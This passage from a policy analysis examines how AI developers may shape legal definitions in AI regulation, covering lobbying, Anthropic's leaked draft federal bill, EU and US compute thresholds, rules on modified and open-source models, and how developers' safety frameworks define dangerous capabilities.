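A larger problem is that citations are a poor measure of what a developer knows. The companies in Wagner's storage-tank case had data about their own plants. An AI developer could similarly write, "our customers fine-tune this model thousands of times a month, so a duty on every modified version would be unworkable". That sentence cites nothing, but it could still determine which modified versions an official makes subject to the duty. A university needs ten references because it has to get its facts from other sources.

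The study also cannot show whether any comment influenced a rule, since many of the dockets have not produced one. Tran and colleagues cite research by Alexander Love on 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cite comments that they reject, especially from well-resourced groups, to protect themselves in court. None of the state definitions in force or due to take effect came out of a federal docket. The comment data therefore somewhat weaken the suspicion that developers shape definitions through public comments on federal rules, but they do not cover private meetings or drafting.

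Some written requests never enter a docket. *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023) cites an OpenAI white paper as an example of capture. The white paper urged European regulators to interpret the AI Act's high-risk category narrowly for general-purpose systems. The final Act gave general-purpose models a separate chapter with separate duties. OpenAI may have influenced that decision, but legislators had another good reason for it, because the high-risk categories describe uses, such as screening job applicants, and a general-purpose model has no single use.

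### Private meetings

Wei and colleagues report that 77 per cent of the meetings on AI that senior members of the European Commission registered in 2023 were with industry. In Washington, industry hired 85 per cent of the lobbyists who worked on AI that year, and the total number of AI lobbyists had more than doubled since 2022. These shares are close to industry's 81 per cent of formal comments on the EPA's air toxics rules. They are far less lopsided than industry's early contacts with the EPA, but the registers leave out dinners, conferences and most conversations with junior staff, who often do the drafting.

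An expert at a European think tank told Wei that the period before a proposal exists may matter most, "because it fixes what [a draft] law looks like". Yackee found that private conversations at this stage changed some transport rules. Nobody has done a comparable study of AI, so it is unknown how many early meetings about AI law covered definitions or whether they changed any.

The interviews suggest how the meetings work. A technical researcher said governments often defer heavily to what looks like an industry consensus, and trade associations can create that impression even when a few large members decide the association's position. A former congressional staffer said companies prefer to argue "in the technical weeds" and compared this to debating the military with the military's own statistics. The staffer also thought that giving congressional offices more technical experts sometimes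 made those offices less likely to pursue the most extreme kinds of regulation. This could be a sign of industry influence, particularly if industry pays for the posts, or the experts could have found real flaws in the proposals.

Companies sometimes hire people who know the officials. The top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum.

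### Anthropic's draft bill

The clearest example of a developer writing legislation is the draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress before Politico published it on 16 October 2026. A company spokesperson said the text represented proposals Anthropic had been advocating since June (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026).

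Under the draft, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess the developers and their frontier models. A developer could pay its own evaluator as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a listed kind would have 72 hours to report it to the department. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage, and only if the danger came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control.

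Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the bill would require Commerce to ask a federal court for an order and make the case itself. No other agency or official could suspend a model. The bill would also override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety or civil rights.

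Safety advocates attacked the draft within days, mostly by comparing it with the FRONTIER Act, the bipartisan bill already before the House. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, sets out their case:

- Evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the legal think tank LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price.
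- The court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator. It would have to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.
- State legislatures and courts could no longer suspend a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought this would probably make dangerous models harder to stop than they are under existing law.
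- Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model. With state laws overridden, only Congress could tighten the rules.

If a developer gets its wording for a definition into a statute that only Congress can update, that wording stays in law for as long as Congress is deadlocked, even if the technology changes completely.

Hashim also thinks the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in places. It had good provisions on how companies protect their systems, and it covered models that escape containment and AI systems that automate AI research. A developer's inside knowledge apparently helped with these subjects, as one would expect.

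Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied in a post, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that federal policymakers had wanted to see the company's ideas as a bill, and that Anthropic had shared the text with a few congressional offices. Cimino also said that the power to halt a model needed guarding against abuse, but that the bar should not be "so high that the power never gets used". Cimino promised to revise the language on state laws to make clearer that states would keep a role in areas such as standards for evaluators, and was open to reconsidering the harm thresholds, which Anthropic had "pulled directly from existing standards in California law".

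Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, was unpersuaded. He argued that a company that circulates a bill is offering a starting point for negotiation, and that this starting point was too low. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in early December that he had not read the text and that the team had gone beyond the intended scope of the work. He too said that some congressional offices had asked for it.

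If so, the episode resembles the EPA's early contacts with companies. The agency started more than a third of those contacts. Officials who lack time or expertise ask for a draft, and the company that supplies one chooses the first version of every definition. The harm thresholds also show how wording can gain authority as it passes from one legislature to another. Anthropic publicly supported California's law before it passed, and a year later the company could present the law's thresholds to Congress as an existing standard.

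Anthropic's draft does not meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, which requires a rule that has moved away from the public interest, because the draft has not changed any law. It is still unusually good evidence of what a developer asked for. It also shows how much scrutiny depends on disclosure, since the critics got the text through a leak. The faults they alleged were in the legal procedure, so a lawyer could find them by reading the text, without secret test results. A flaw in a technical definition, such as which computing operations count towards a threshold, would have been harder for them to spot.

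### Codes and standards

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI had a more open drafting process. Thirteen independent experts led the work between autumn 2024 and July 2025, and about a thousand people and organisations took part, including academics, civil society groups and companies. But the Commission arranged separate workshops where model providers could talk to the experts directly. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, complained in 2025 that other participants had much less access and often met the drafters only in large online sessions.

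There is a fair argument for the extra workshops, since providers have to carry out the code and know which of its measures are practical. People who did not work for the providers also made the final choice of words. But civil society groups cannot contradict a provider's claim that a test is impossible if they never hear it. The FCC handles this problem better by letting participants reply to each other's comments.

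Committees of engineers write the technical standards that support the Act's rules on high-risk systems. The main committee, JTC 21, belongs to the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 143 members in early 2025, 55 per cent of them from companies or consultancies. Industry had a larger majority in most of the US comment records, but commenters only react to a text, whereas committee members help write it. Volunteers also need an employer who will pay for years of meetings. One expert told Wei and colleagues that companies have more resources for this work, and another suggested that some firms might be deliberately delaying it. Delay can benefit a company because officials are reluctant to enforce a duty before anyone has agreed how to meet it.

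European companies, as well as large American ones, tried to change the text of the AI Act. Two of Wei's interviewees independently mentioned Mistral, a French start-up that was only months old when negotiators were settling the Act in late 2023. Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder and former senior French official with a reputation as a critic of the technology industry, lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company from requirements. Other interviewees said that lobbyists in Europe appealed to governments' wish to protect national companies. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy jointly proposed replacing binding rules on foundation models with codes of conduct.

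They did not get that. The final Act has binding duties for all general-purpose models, but it exempts developers who release a model openly from some of the paperwork, unless the model is in the stricter tier. Mistral published its early models openly and so stood to benefit. This is decent evidence that smaller firms had some effect, although many researchers and non-profits also wanted an exemption for open models. Mistral's advantage came from a well-connected founder and a government that wanted a national champion, and had little to do with knowing more about AI than officials did. Better technical staff in Brussels would not have changed the founder's connections or the government's aims.

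### Terms that companies publish

A company can also influence a law without asking lawmakers for anything. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, an early safety framework, and other developers followed with similar documents. California, New York and Illinois now require large developers to publish this kind of framework, which companies originally devised for themselves. In early 2024, one of Wei's interviewees had warned that such announcements "essentially" set the agenda for regulation.

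Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that AI companies now use technology both to avoid laws and to change them. The distinction comes from the legal scholar Tim Wu, who wrote in 2003 that people can reduce the burden of a law by avoiding it, as file-sharing services tried to do by designing their networks around copyright rules, or by changing it, usually through lobbying. Training a model on synthetic data, for example, may take it outside a privacy law that covers only personal information. Safety evaluations can change future law by establishing the companies as the technical authority and steering legislators towards voluntary commitments.

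OpenAI told the US government in 2023 that it should focus on maturing "nascent" methods for evaluating risks and capabilities. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, made a similar argument in 2024 against SB 1047, the California bill that preceded SB 53. He wrote that the "nascency" of the science was a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early. Companies do much of this science, so they have some control over how long it stays immature.

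Still, the claim was true, because tests for dangerous capabilities were crude in 2024 and a law that wrote one into its definitions would soon have been outdated. Yew and Judge accept that the technologies they discuss may do what companies say they do. They argue that a method can protect the public and also serve its owner's legal interests, and that officials should examine both. The warning is useful, but it doesn't show that any particular definition would have been different. Legislators may have copied the companies' frameworks because nobody had a better model.

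### Terms from universities and think tanks

Much of the vocabulary of AI law came from people other than developers. Researchers at Stanford University introduced the term "foundation model" in 2021, and the definition that the three state laws and the federal bill share is close to theirs. The idea behind the safety frameworks also owes a good deal to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and was formerly called ARC Evals. Developers may therefore simply have had to accept definitions that other people wrote.

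The 10²⁶ threshold in the state laws is a good test of this explanation because its origin is fairly easy to trace. SB 53 counts "integer or floating-point operations", an unusual phrase that also appears in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. The order required companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. SB 1047 took the number from the order in 2024, and SB 53 kept it after the governor vetoed the earlier bill. President Trump had revoked the order by the time New York and Illinois adopted the threshold.

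The number had appeared in print a few months before the order. In July 2023, Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research non-profit, and 23 co-authors published *Frontier AI Regulation*. They suggested that a regulator might cover any foundation model trained with more than a certain amount of compute, and gave 10²⁶ FLOP as an example. The co-authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, as well as academics and other non-profit researchers, so the paper only partly supports the view that think tanks supplied the term. It came from a community in which people from companies and think tanks wrote together and often moved between the two.

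Wei and colleagues describe several reasons why such closeness could matter. University researchers often depend on companies for computing power, and companies can promote academics who already agree with them, so they don't need to pay anyone to change their mind. One interviewee recalled that, at an AI ethics conference, they asked a small group of critics of corporate influence how many had ever been affiliated with Google DeepMind, and a large share had.

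None of this shows that developers chose 10²⁶. The threshold suited them in 2023, since outside estimates put even GPT-4 well below it, but it also suited anyone who wanted to regulate only future models. When companies openly pushed for a higher threshold during the negotiations on the EU AI Act, legislators still settled on 10²⁵, a tenth of the American figure. The executive order gave no reason for its number, so the public record doesn't show whether officials took it from the paper, a company or their own advisers.

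## What counts as a model

It is easy to see that California's compute threshold is ten times as high as the EU's, but harder to see which operations a developer has to count towards a threshold, or when a modified model becomes a new one. Those rules can put a model above or below the threshold just as a change in the number can, and developers know this kind of detail best.

### The thresholds and what they cost to reach

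The EU's two thresholds carry different duties. Above 10²³ FLOP, the provider of a general-purpose model must normally document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Above 10²⁵, the AI Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm of a kind specific to the most advanced models. The provider must also assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The three US states start at 10²⁶ and add a $500 million revenue test, whereas the EU does not use revenue to decide which models it covers.

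The gaps between these numbers are easier to grasp as money. The table assumes that a developer rents Nvidia H100 chips at $2 an hour and runs them at half their peak speed. The hourly price is only illustrative, and the totals leave out staff, data and failed experiments.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Chip-hours | Rental cost | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 5,600 | $11,000 | Draft EU test for a general-purpose model, April 2025 |
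| 10²³ | 56,000 | $110,000 | Final EU test for a general-purpose model |
| 10²⁵ | 5.6 million | $11 million | EU presumption of systemic risk |
| 10²⁶ | 56 million | $110 million | "Frontier model" in three US states |

A university group could afford the training run at 10²² operations, and a well-funded start-up the one at 10²⁵. A threshold of 10²⁶ exempts small firms almost automatically, because a developer would have to decide to spend $110 million on chips to reach it.

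New York's RAISE Act originally had a cost test too, a floor of $100 million in computing costs, and it also covered models distilled from larger ones, according to *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an August 2026 commentary from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. The March 2026 amendments replaced both provisions with California's wording. At the prices above, the cost floor would have exempted almost no models at first but more as computing got cheaper, so removing it made the law slightly broader. Removing the distillation clause made the law narrower, though legislators may have dropped it simply because they were copying California, which never had one.

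### Which operations count

A recital to the AI Act says that the total for the 10²⁵ threshold includes computation meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment. It names pre-training (the long first run on a huge body of data), fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, which is training material that an AI model has written. The European Commission turned this into more detailed rules in its July 2025 guidelines:

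| Activity | Counts towards 10²⁵? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including data the developer throws away | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training other models whose parameters go into the new one | Yes |
| Training a larger model whose outputs the new one learns from | No |
| Training a separate model to score answers | No |
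| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |
| Experiments that only taught the engineers something | No |

The Commission's list has no separate entry for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a scoring system rates the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make the better attempts more likely. The Commission's general rule still covers it, because developers must count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. They can leave out the compute that trained the scoring model. California's statute expressly includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but doesn't mention synthetic data.

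In distillation, a developer trains a small model on a large one's outputs. The EU rules make the developer count the compute that produced those outputs, if the outputs are private, but not the compute that trained the large model. This exclusion is reasonable because a company that learns from a competitor's model usually can't know how much compute went into it, and a full count would make every small derivative look more powerful than the model it learned from. But it also means that a small model can gain much of a large one's ability while staying far below the compute threshold.

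Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. By the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D, where C is training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, that takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. One trillion of the tokens are synthetic. To produce them, the developer generated ten trillion tokens with its larger model, which has 300 billion parameters, and kept the best tenth. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the synthetic data took 2 × (3 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training the larger model, also on 15 trillion tokens, took 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

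| What the developer counts | Total FLOP | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|
| Only the training of the new model | 9.0 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Also the synthetic text it kept | 9.6 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Also the synthetic text it threw away | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| Also the training of the larger model | 4.2 × 10²⁵ | Yes |

The EU uses the count that includes discarded text, so it presumes that this model poses systemic risk. If the developer published the synthetic data, the wording of the guidelines would let the developer exclude the whole 6 × 10²⁴, and the model would fall below the threshold. If every total were ten times larger, the same choice would decide whether the model was "frontier" in California, where the statute leaves more room for argument.

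The permitted error also matters near a threshold. The EU allows an error of 30 per cent of the reported figure, so a model that took 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP could be reported as 9.3 × 10²⁴ and still be within the margin. The provider has to document its assumptions, but an official would need the company's records to dispute the figure.

### When a modified model is a new one

Many companies adapt models that someone else trained. If the AI Act treated all of them as providers, a hospital that tuned a model on its own medical notes might have to document it for regulators. If none were providers, a company could retrain an openly available model so heavily that the original developer's risk assessment no longer described it, and nobody would have to write a new assessment.

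The Commission treats whoever modifies a model as a new provider if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Training compute depends on the number of parameters and tokens, and a modification usually doesn't change the number of parameters, so the rule mostly tests how much data the modifier used. A company that modified a model trained on 15 trillion tokens would have to train it on more than five trillion additional tokens to count as a new provider. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may be that large today and describes the rule as primarily forward-looking.

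The draft rule was much stricter. The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, a working paper from April 2025, proposed fixed thresholds of about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP for the ordinary duties and 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the duties on systemic risk, each a third of the legal threshold. The Commission justified switching to a relative test by arguing that the same extra data takes more compute on a larger model, so a fixed threshold would treat a light change to a large model like a heavy change to a small one.

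Under the relative test, a developer that keeps its training compute secret can bring customers who modify its model under the law. A modifier that can neither find out nor estimate the original model's compute must instead apply a cutoff of one third of the legal threshold. If the original took 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a modifier that knows this becomes a provider at 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, while one that cannot find out or estimate it becomes a provider at 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 40 times lower.

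The final rule also created a small gap. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and another adds 2.5 × 10²⁴, bringing the total above the threshold of 10²⁵. Under the working paper, the second company would have taken on the duties for systemic risk, because the AI Office added the two amounts together. Under the final criterion, it does not count as a provider because it added only 31 per cent of the original compute, and the original developer never crossed the threshold.

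The one-third compute threshold is also a crude measure of danger. A developer may spend months training a model to refuse requests for help with weapons, and someone else can undo much of that training with a small amount of fine-tuning. The Commission calls the threshold only indicative. Its underlying test is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so it could still act in such a case. But a company that checked only the threshold would conclude that it had no duties.

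Different rules apply when the original developer makes the changes. The AI Office had proposed to treat a large enough modification as a distinct model that needed its own documentation. In the final guidelines, everything the developer builds on one pre-training run counts as the same model. Developers therefore don't need separate documentation for every update, but they must keep assessing and reducing systemic risk throughout the model's life.

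### What counts as open source

Under the AI Act, providers of open-source models don't have to write technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, or, if they are outside the EU, appoint a representative there. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. The exemption ends if the model poses systemic risk, so a provider whose open model is trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations loses it unless the Commission accepts that the model isn't among the most advanced.

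For a model to count as open source in the EU, its provider must publish its parameters and information on its architecture and use. The licence must also let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model, and it cannot limit the model to research or require large customers to buy a separate licence. Meta's Llama licences have included such a requirement for companies with more than 700 million monthly users, so a model under those terms would not count as open source, although Meta has long called Llama open.

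The Commission relaxed some of these conditions after the consultation. In the working paper, a licence could restrict use only to ensure that people credited the developer and passed the model on under comparable terms. The final guidelines also accept proportionate restrictions on uses that would seriously endanger public safety or fundamental rights. This change is hard to object to, since the earlier wording would have penalised a developer for banning dangerous uses.

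The AI Office had also proposed that selling technical support would generally count as charging for the model. Under the final text, it counts only if users have to buy the support or can't run the model without it. This change helped companies that give away a model and sell support for it, including some of the smaller European developers that governments wanted to encourage.

### From 10²² to 10²³

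The rise from 10²² to 10²³ in the test for a general-purpose model was one of several changes between April and July 2025:

| | April working paper | July guidelines | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute test | Above 10²² FLOP | Above 10²³ FLOP | Narrower |
| What the model generates | Text or images | Text, speech, or images and video from text | Mostly broader |
| Modified by another company | A third of the legal threshold | A third of the original model's compute | Narrower |
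| Error allowed in estimates | 5% | 30% | Looser |
| Estimate due before training | Pre-training only | All training compute | Stricter |
| Open-source licences | Few restrictions on use allowed | Safety restrictions also allowed | Easier to qualify |

Most of the changes helped companies, as did most changes to the EPA's air toxics rules, but some did not. The AI Office had also suggested that a model trained only on code might fall outside the definition because coding is a narrow task. The Commission dropped that example and clarified that text includes code.

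The threshold changed between the two documents. In both, officials looked at models with about a billion parameters, because a recital to the Act treats models of that size, trained on a large amount of data, as general. The working paper used four models, trained with 3 × 10²¹, 2 × 10²², 7.5 × 10²² and 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP. The Commission removed the two smallest, which it said came from non-commercial researchers, and added six others, all above 10²³. Half of the models on the new list used more than about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, so the choice of examples largely determined the threshold. The additions also reflect a change in practice. Some developers now train very small models on 36 trillion tokens, whereas the working paper's lowest-compute model with a published token count was trained on three trillion.

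Showing that developers caused the change would require a request for a higher number, made before July, and some evidence that officials acted on it. One response on the guidelines, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, is in the German parliament's lobby register. It supports compute as an imperfect measure for now, on the grounds that providers will have to track it anyway to calculate their energy use. But the AI Office had chosen compute before it opened the consultation, so this support did not cause the choice. The paper also asks for an alternative test based on capabilities, which the Commission did not adopt, although it left open the use of benchmarks later.

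Officials also had other sources of advice. The expert pool at the Joint Research Centre (2025) had worked on the question since September 2024, and national governments saw a version of the text on 30 June. Any of them could have pointed out that it was odd to regulate an $11,000 training run.

The change of threshold failed the second step of Carpenter and Moss's test, and the consultation record adds nothing that would satisfy the third. The case for capture is stronger for the modification rule, because it may leave some risky models without a responsible provider. But the Commission gave a technical reason that outsiders can check, and no published request connects a developer to the new wording.

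### The case for a measure that developers like

Researchers outside the companies have made much the same case for compute. Heim and Koessler (2024), of the Centre for the Governance of AI, argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* that training compute was then the most suitable metric for picking out general-purpose models that deserve oversight, because it can be quantified and correlates with capabilities and risks. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* treats the threshold as a trigger for closer scrutiny, such as reporting and evaluations. On this view, a threshold only has to find the few models worth examining, with little burden on everyone else, and does not have to identify which models are dangerous.

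Compute is in some respects a good way to decide which models the law covers. Developers can estimate it before a model is finished, whereas they need the finished model to test for dangerous abilities. The AI Office judged in 2025 that benchmarks were still too immature for this purpose. A start-up can also tell from its chip budget, without hiring a lawyer, that it is far below 10²⁶ operations.

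But outsiders can only estimate compute, often imprecisely. Of the 33 models that Epoch AI put at or above 10²⁵ FLOP in mid-2025, it rated only nine estimates as high-precision. For many others, it inferred compute from benchmark scores. When it tried this method on models whose compute was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method put Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B over the EU's threshold, at 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, when the model had actually taken 7.9 × 10²⁴. Epoch AI listed another 22 models that it thought were probably below the threshold but could not rule out.

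A regulator could do better with access to company records. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre, examines how officials might verify the compute totals that developers declare and find undeclared training runs. According to the abstract in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, the options include comparing different ways of measuring the same run, protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell wrote to EU leaders in late 2026 to complain that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results.

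### Is 10²⁵ out of date?

When negotiators settled on the 10²⁵ threshold in 2023, the best-known model above it was GPT-4, which Epoch AI puts at about 2 × 10²⁵. By April 2026, the threshold covered far more than the largest models. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models were likely to pass it within months, and that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one.

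Forecasts from 2025 suggest how quickly any fixed number loses its selectivity:

| Forecast | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, start of 2027 | – | About 30 (scenarios from 10 to 80) |
| *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, end of 2028 | 103 to 306 | 45 to 148 |
| Epoch AI, 2030 | – | About 235 (scenarios from 61 to 528) |

Epoch AI's figures come from *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), which covers only notable, publicly known models and counts all versions built on one training run as a single model. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), whose ranges are 90 per cent confidence intervals, also tests thresholds that move with the largest existing model. A threshold at a tenth of that model's compute would catch about 15 models a year, a number that stays roughly stable through the forecast. The wide ranges make all these figures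 rough, but the two teams agree on the direction. The American threshold has the same problem a few years later.

Epoch AI's mid-2025 list shows who would have gained if developers had won a threshold of 10²⁶ in the 2023 negotiations. It gave a figure for 25 of the 33 models, and 23 of those were below 10²⁶, including two from Mistral and several older models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Only xAI's Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 were above it. Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ today would probably do little for the largest companies' newest models, which are likely to be above that level too. It would mainly benefit smaller developers and the cheaper models that large ones also sell. Although some developers would benefit, Bertuzzi names experts and governments as the ones asking for an update, so the current pressure is not good evidence of developers' influence.

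The Center for Data Innovation thinks the 10²⁶ threshold is out of date as well. It points out that a definition meant for a handful of systems may soon cover a couple of hundred. It also argues that a compute threshold misses some dangerous models. Training methods keep getting more efficient, distillation produces capable small models, and newer "reasoning" models use much of their compute when answering questions, which doesn't count toward the training total.

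These complaints support opposite remedies. If the threshold covers too many harmless models, the Commission should raise it. If efficient small models are becoming dangerous, raising it would exempt more of them. Suppose that a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP can help an amateur make a weapon, and that the compute needed for the same ability falls by two-thirds a year. Two years later, training such a model would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A threshold of 10²⁵ would still cover it, however many other models it also covered, but a threshold of 10²⁶ would not.

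The right threshold depends on what the law is for. The AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Commission doesn't treat this as a fixed level. That favours a threshold that rises as the most advanced models improve. But a weapon is no less dangerous because better models have appeared, so someone who cares mainly about absolute danger has reason to keep the threshold fixed.

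The Act already lets providers seek exemptions for models that the threshold catches needlessly. A provider whose model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP can argue that it is no longer among the most advanced, and the Commission will consider how far the model exceeds the threshold. Safeguards do not justify an exemption, because the Commission regards them as a way to manage the risk, not as proof that there is none. But each request takes officials' time, and dozens could keep a small office busy with the least worrying models.

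As of August 2026, the Commission had not used its power to change the threshold. The European Commission's *Article 52* also requires it to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. A complete list would help settle the argument, because outsiders could see how many models the threshold covers and whether they look dangerous.

### GPT-4.1 and the word "frontier"

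In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, the report on risks and test results that the company usually publishes with a major release. A spokesperson told the news site TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, so it would not get a separate card. No law in force at the time required one, and OpenAI was free to decide what "frontier" meant.

Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.1 probably took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, because it performed better than GPT-4.5 and OpenAI had more hardware by then. It labels this estimate speculative and gives no figure. If the estimate is right, the EU would presume that GPT-4.1 poses systemic risk, although models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. California would count it as a "frontier" model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and only OpenAI can say with confidence whether it did.

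OpenAI had a reasonable case. It released o3, a more capable model, with a system card in the same week, so GPT-4.1 was not its strongest model. But a developer that uses "frontier" this way can make any model stop qualifying by releasing a better one, even if the older model is dangerous. A compute threshold removes that option, because a model's training compute does not fall when a stronger model appears. In the EU, a developer can still argue that its model is no longer among the most advanced, but its duties continue until the Commission agrees.

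## What counts as a dangerous capability

Regulators can use training compute to identify models that deserve a closer look, but it doesn't measure whether a model would help someone build a weapon. AI laws describe that kind of danger in three ways. The EU compares a model with the most advanced ones. The US state laws describe the harm a model might cause, and they also hold large developers to the capability thresholds those developers set in their safety frameworks.

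### Comparison with the most advanced models

The EU's stricter duties apply to models with "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The duties cover models above the compute threshold and any smaller model that the Commission designates as equally capable.

The definition doesn't name any dangerous abilities, so officials have to decide which abilities to compare. Suppose the leading model scores 90 on a coding test and 70 on a biology test, and a competitor's model scores 60 and 70. The two models are equally good at biology, but the competitor's average is 65 against the leader's 80. A provider that wanted an exemption would rather be compared on the average. The EU's code of practice, as the Center for Data Innovation notes, narrows the question to four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents; loss of control; cyberattacks;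 and harmful manipulation. Someone still has to decide which test scores indicate each danger.

### Fifty casualties or a billion dollars

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk partly by the size of the harm. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. Anthropic borrowed the damage figure for its draft federal bill.

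These numbers describe an event that has not happened. Suppose a developer estimates that its model raises the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 1,000 people from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000. The attack would far exceed the limit of 50, but the statute sets no figure for what counts as a "material" risk, so it doesn't settle whether an extra 2 in 10,000 qualifies. The developer has to make the estimate, and it has most of the evidence.

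The words "single incident" matter too. Ten separate attacks that each injured 40 people would harm 400 people without reaching the threshold once.

### Writing the threshold

A safety framework is supposed to turn these broad harms into something a company can test for. The company sets the threshold, designs and runs the test, and judges the result. The law then requires the company to do what it said it would do if a model reaches that threshold.

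In their 2025 versions, the frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had a threshold for help with biological weapons, but they worded it differently:

| Developer | Who gets the help | What the help must achieve |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A novice with a basic relevant background | Creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with using the tools of 2021 |
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Creating or obtaining a weapon and deploying it |
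| Google DeepMind | Someone with low to medium resources | More expected harm, on a severe scale, in set scenarios |

In a hypothetical trial, two groups of science graduates attempt a laboratory exercise with a harmless stand-in for a dangerous agent. Thirty per cent of those with access to an AI model succeed, compared with 10 per cent of those with only a search engine. The model does not help with the later step of releasing the agent.

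The model probably crosses OpenAI's threshold, because it helps novices create a known threat. It doesn't cross Anthropic's if the wording is read literally, because the graduates can't deploy what they made, although a cautious reader might reply that making it was the hard part. Google DeepMind would have to estimate how much harm the extra successes could cause, and careful analysts could disagree about that. All three definitions are defensible. A state that holds each company to its own definition could therefore require different safeguards for identical models.

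### Designing and judging the test

GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a model reaches this level if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets.

No single test measures whether a capability is dangerous. OpenAI studied past cyberattacks and concluded that the severe ones required three skills: finding flaws an attacker can use, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and doing so consistently. It chose one benchmark for each skill. Two of the benchmarks use public material, and OpenAI built the third, Cyber Range, itself.

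Cyber Range contains 15 simulated attacks on computer networks. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 12 of them, compared with eight for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. A model gets 16 tries at each scenario and passes if it succeeds once. If its chance of success on each try is 10 per cent, its chance of passing is

1 − 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.81

so a model that fails nine times out of ten will usually pass. This is a sensible rule, since a real attacker can try again as well. But a company that required success in most of the tries could report a far lower score for the same model.

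The gap between the models was narrower on the consistency benchmark. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90 per cent and GPT-5.2-Codex, which OpenAI had judged not consistent enough for "High", scored 87 per cent. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the difference is about three attempts out of 102. The Cyber Range results are much better grounds for treating the two models differently.
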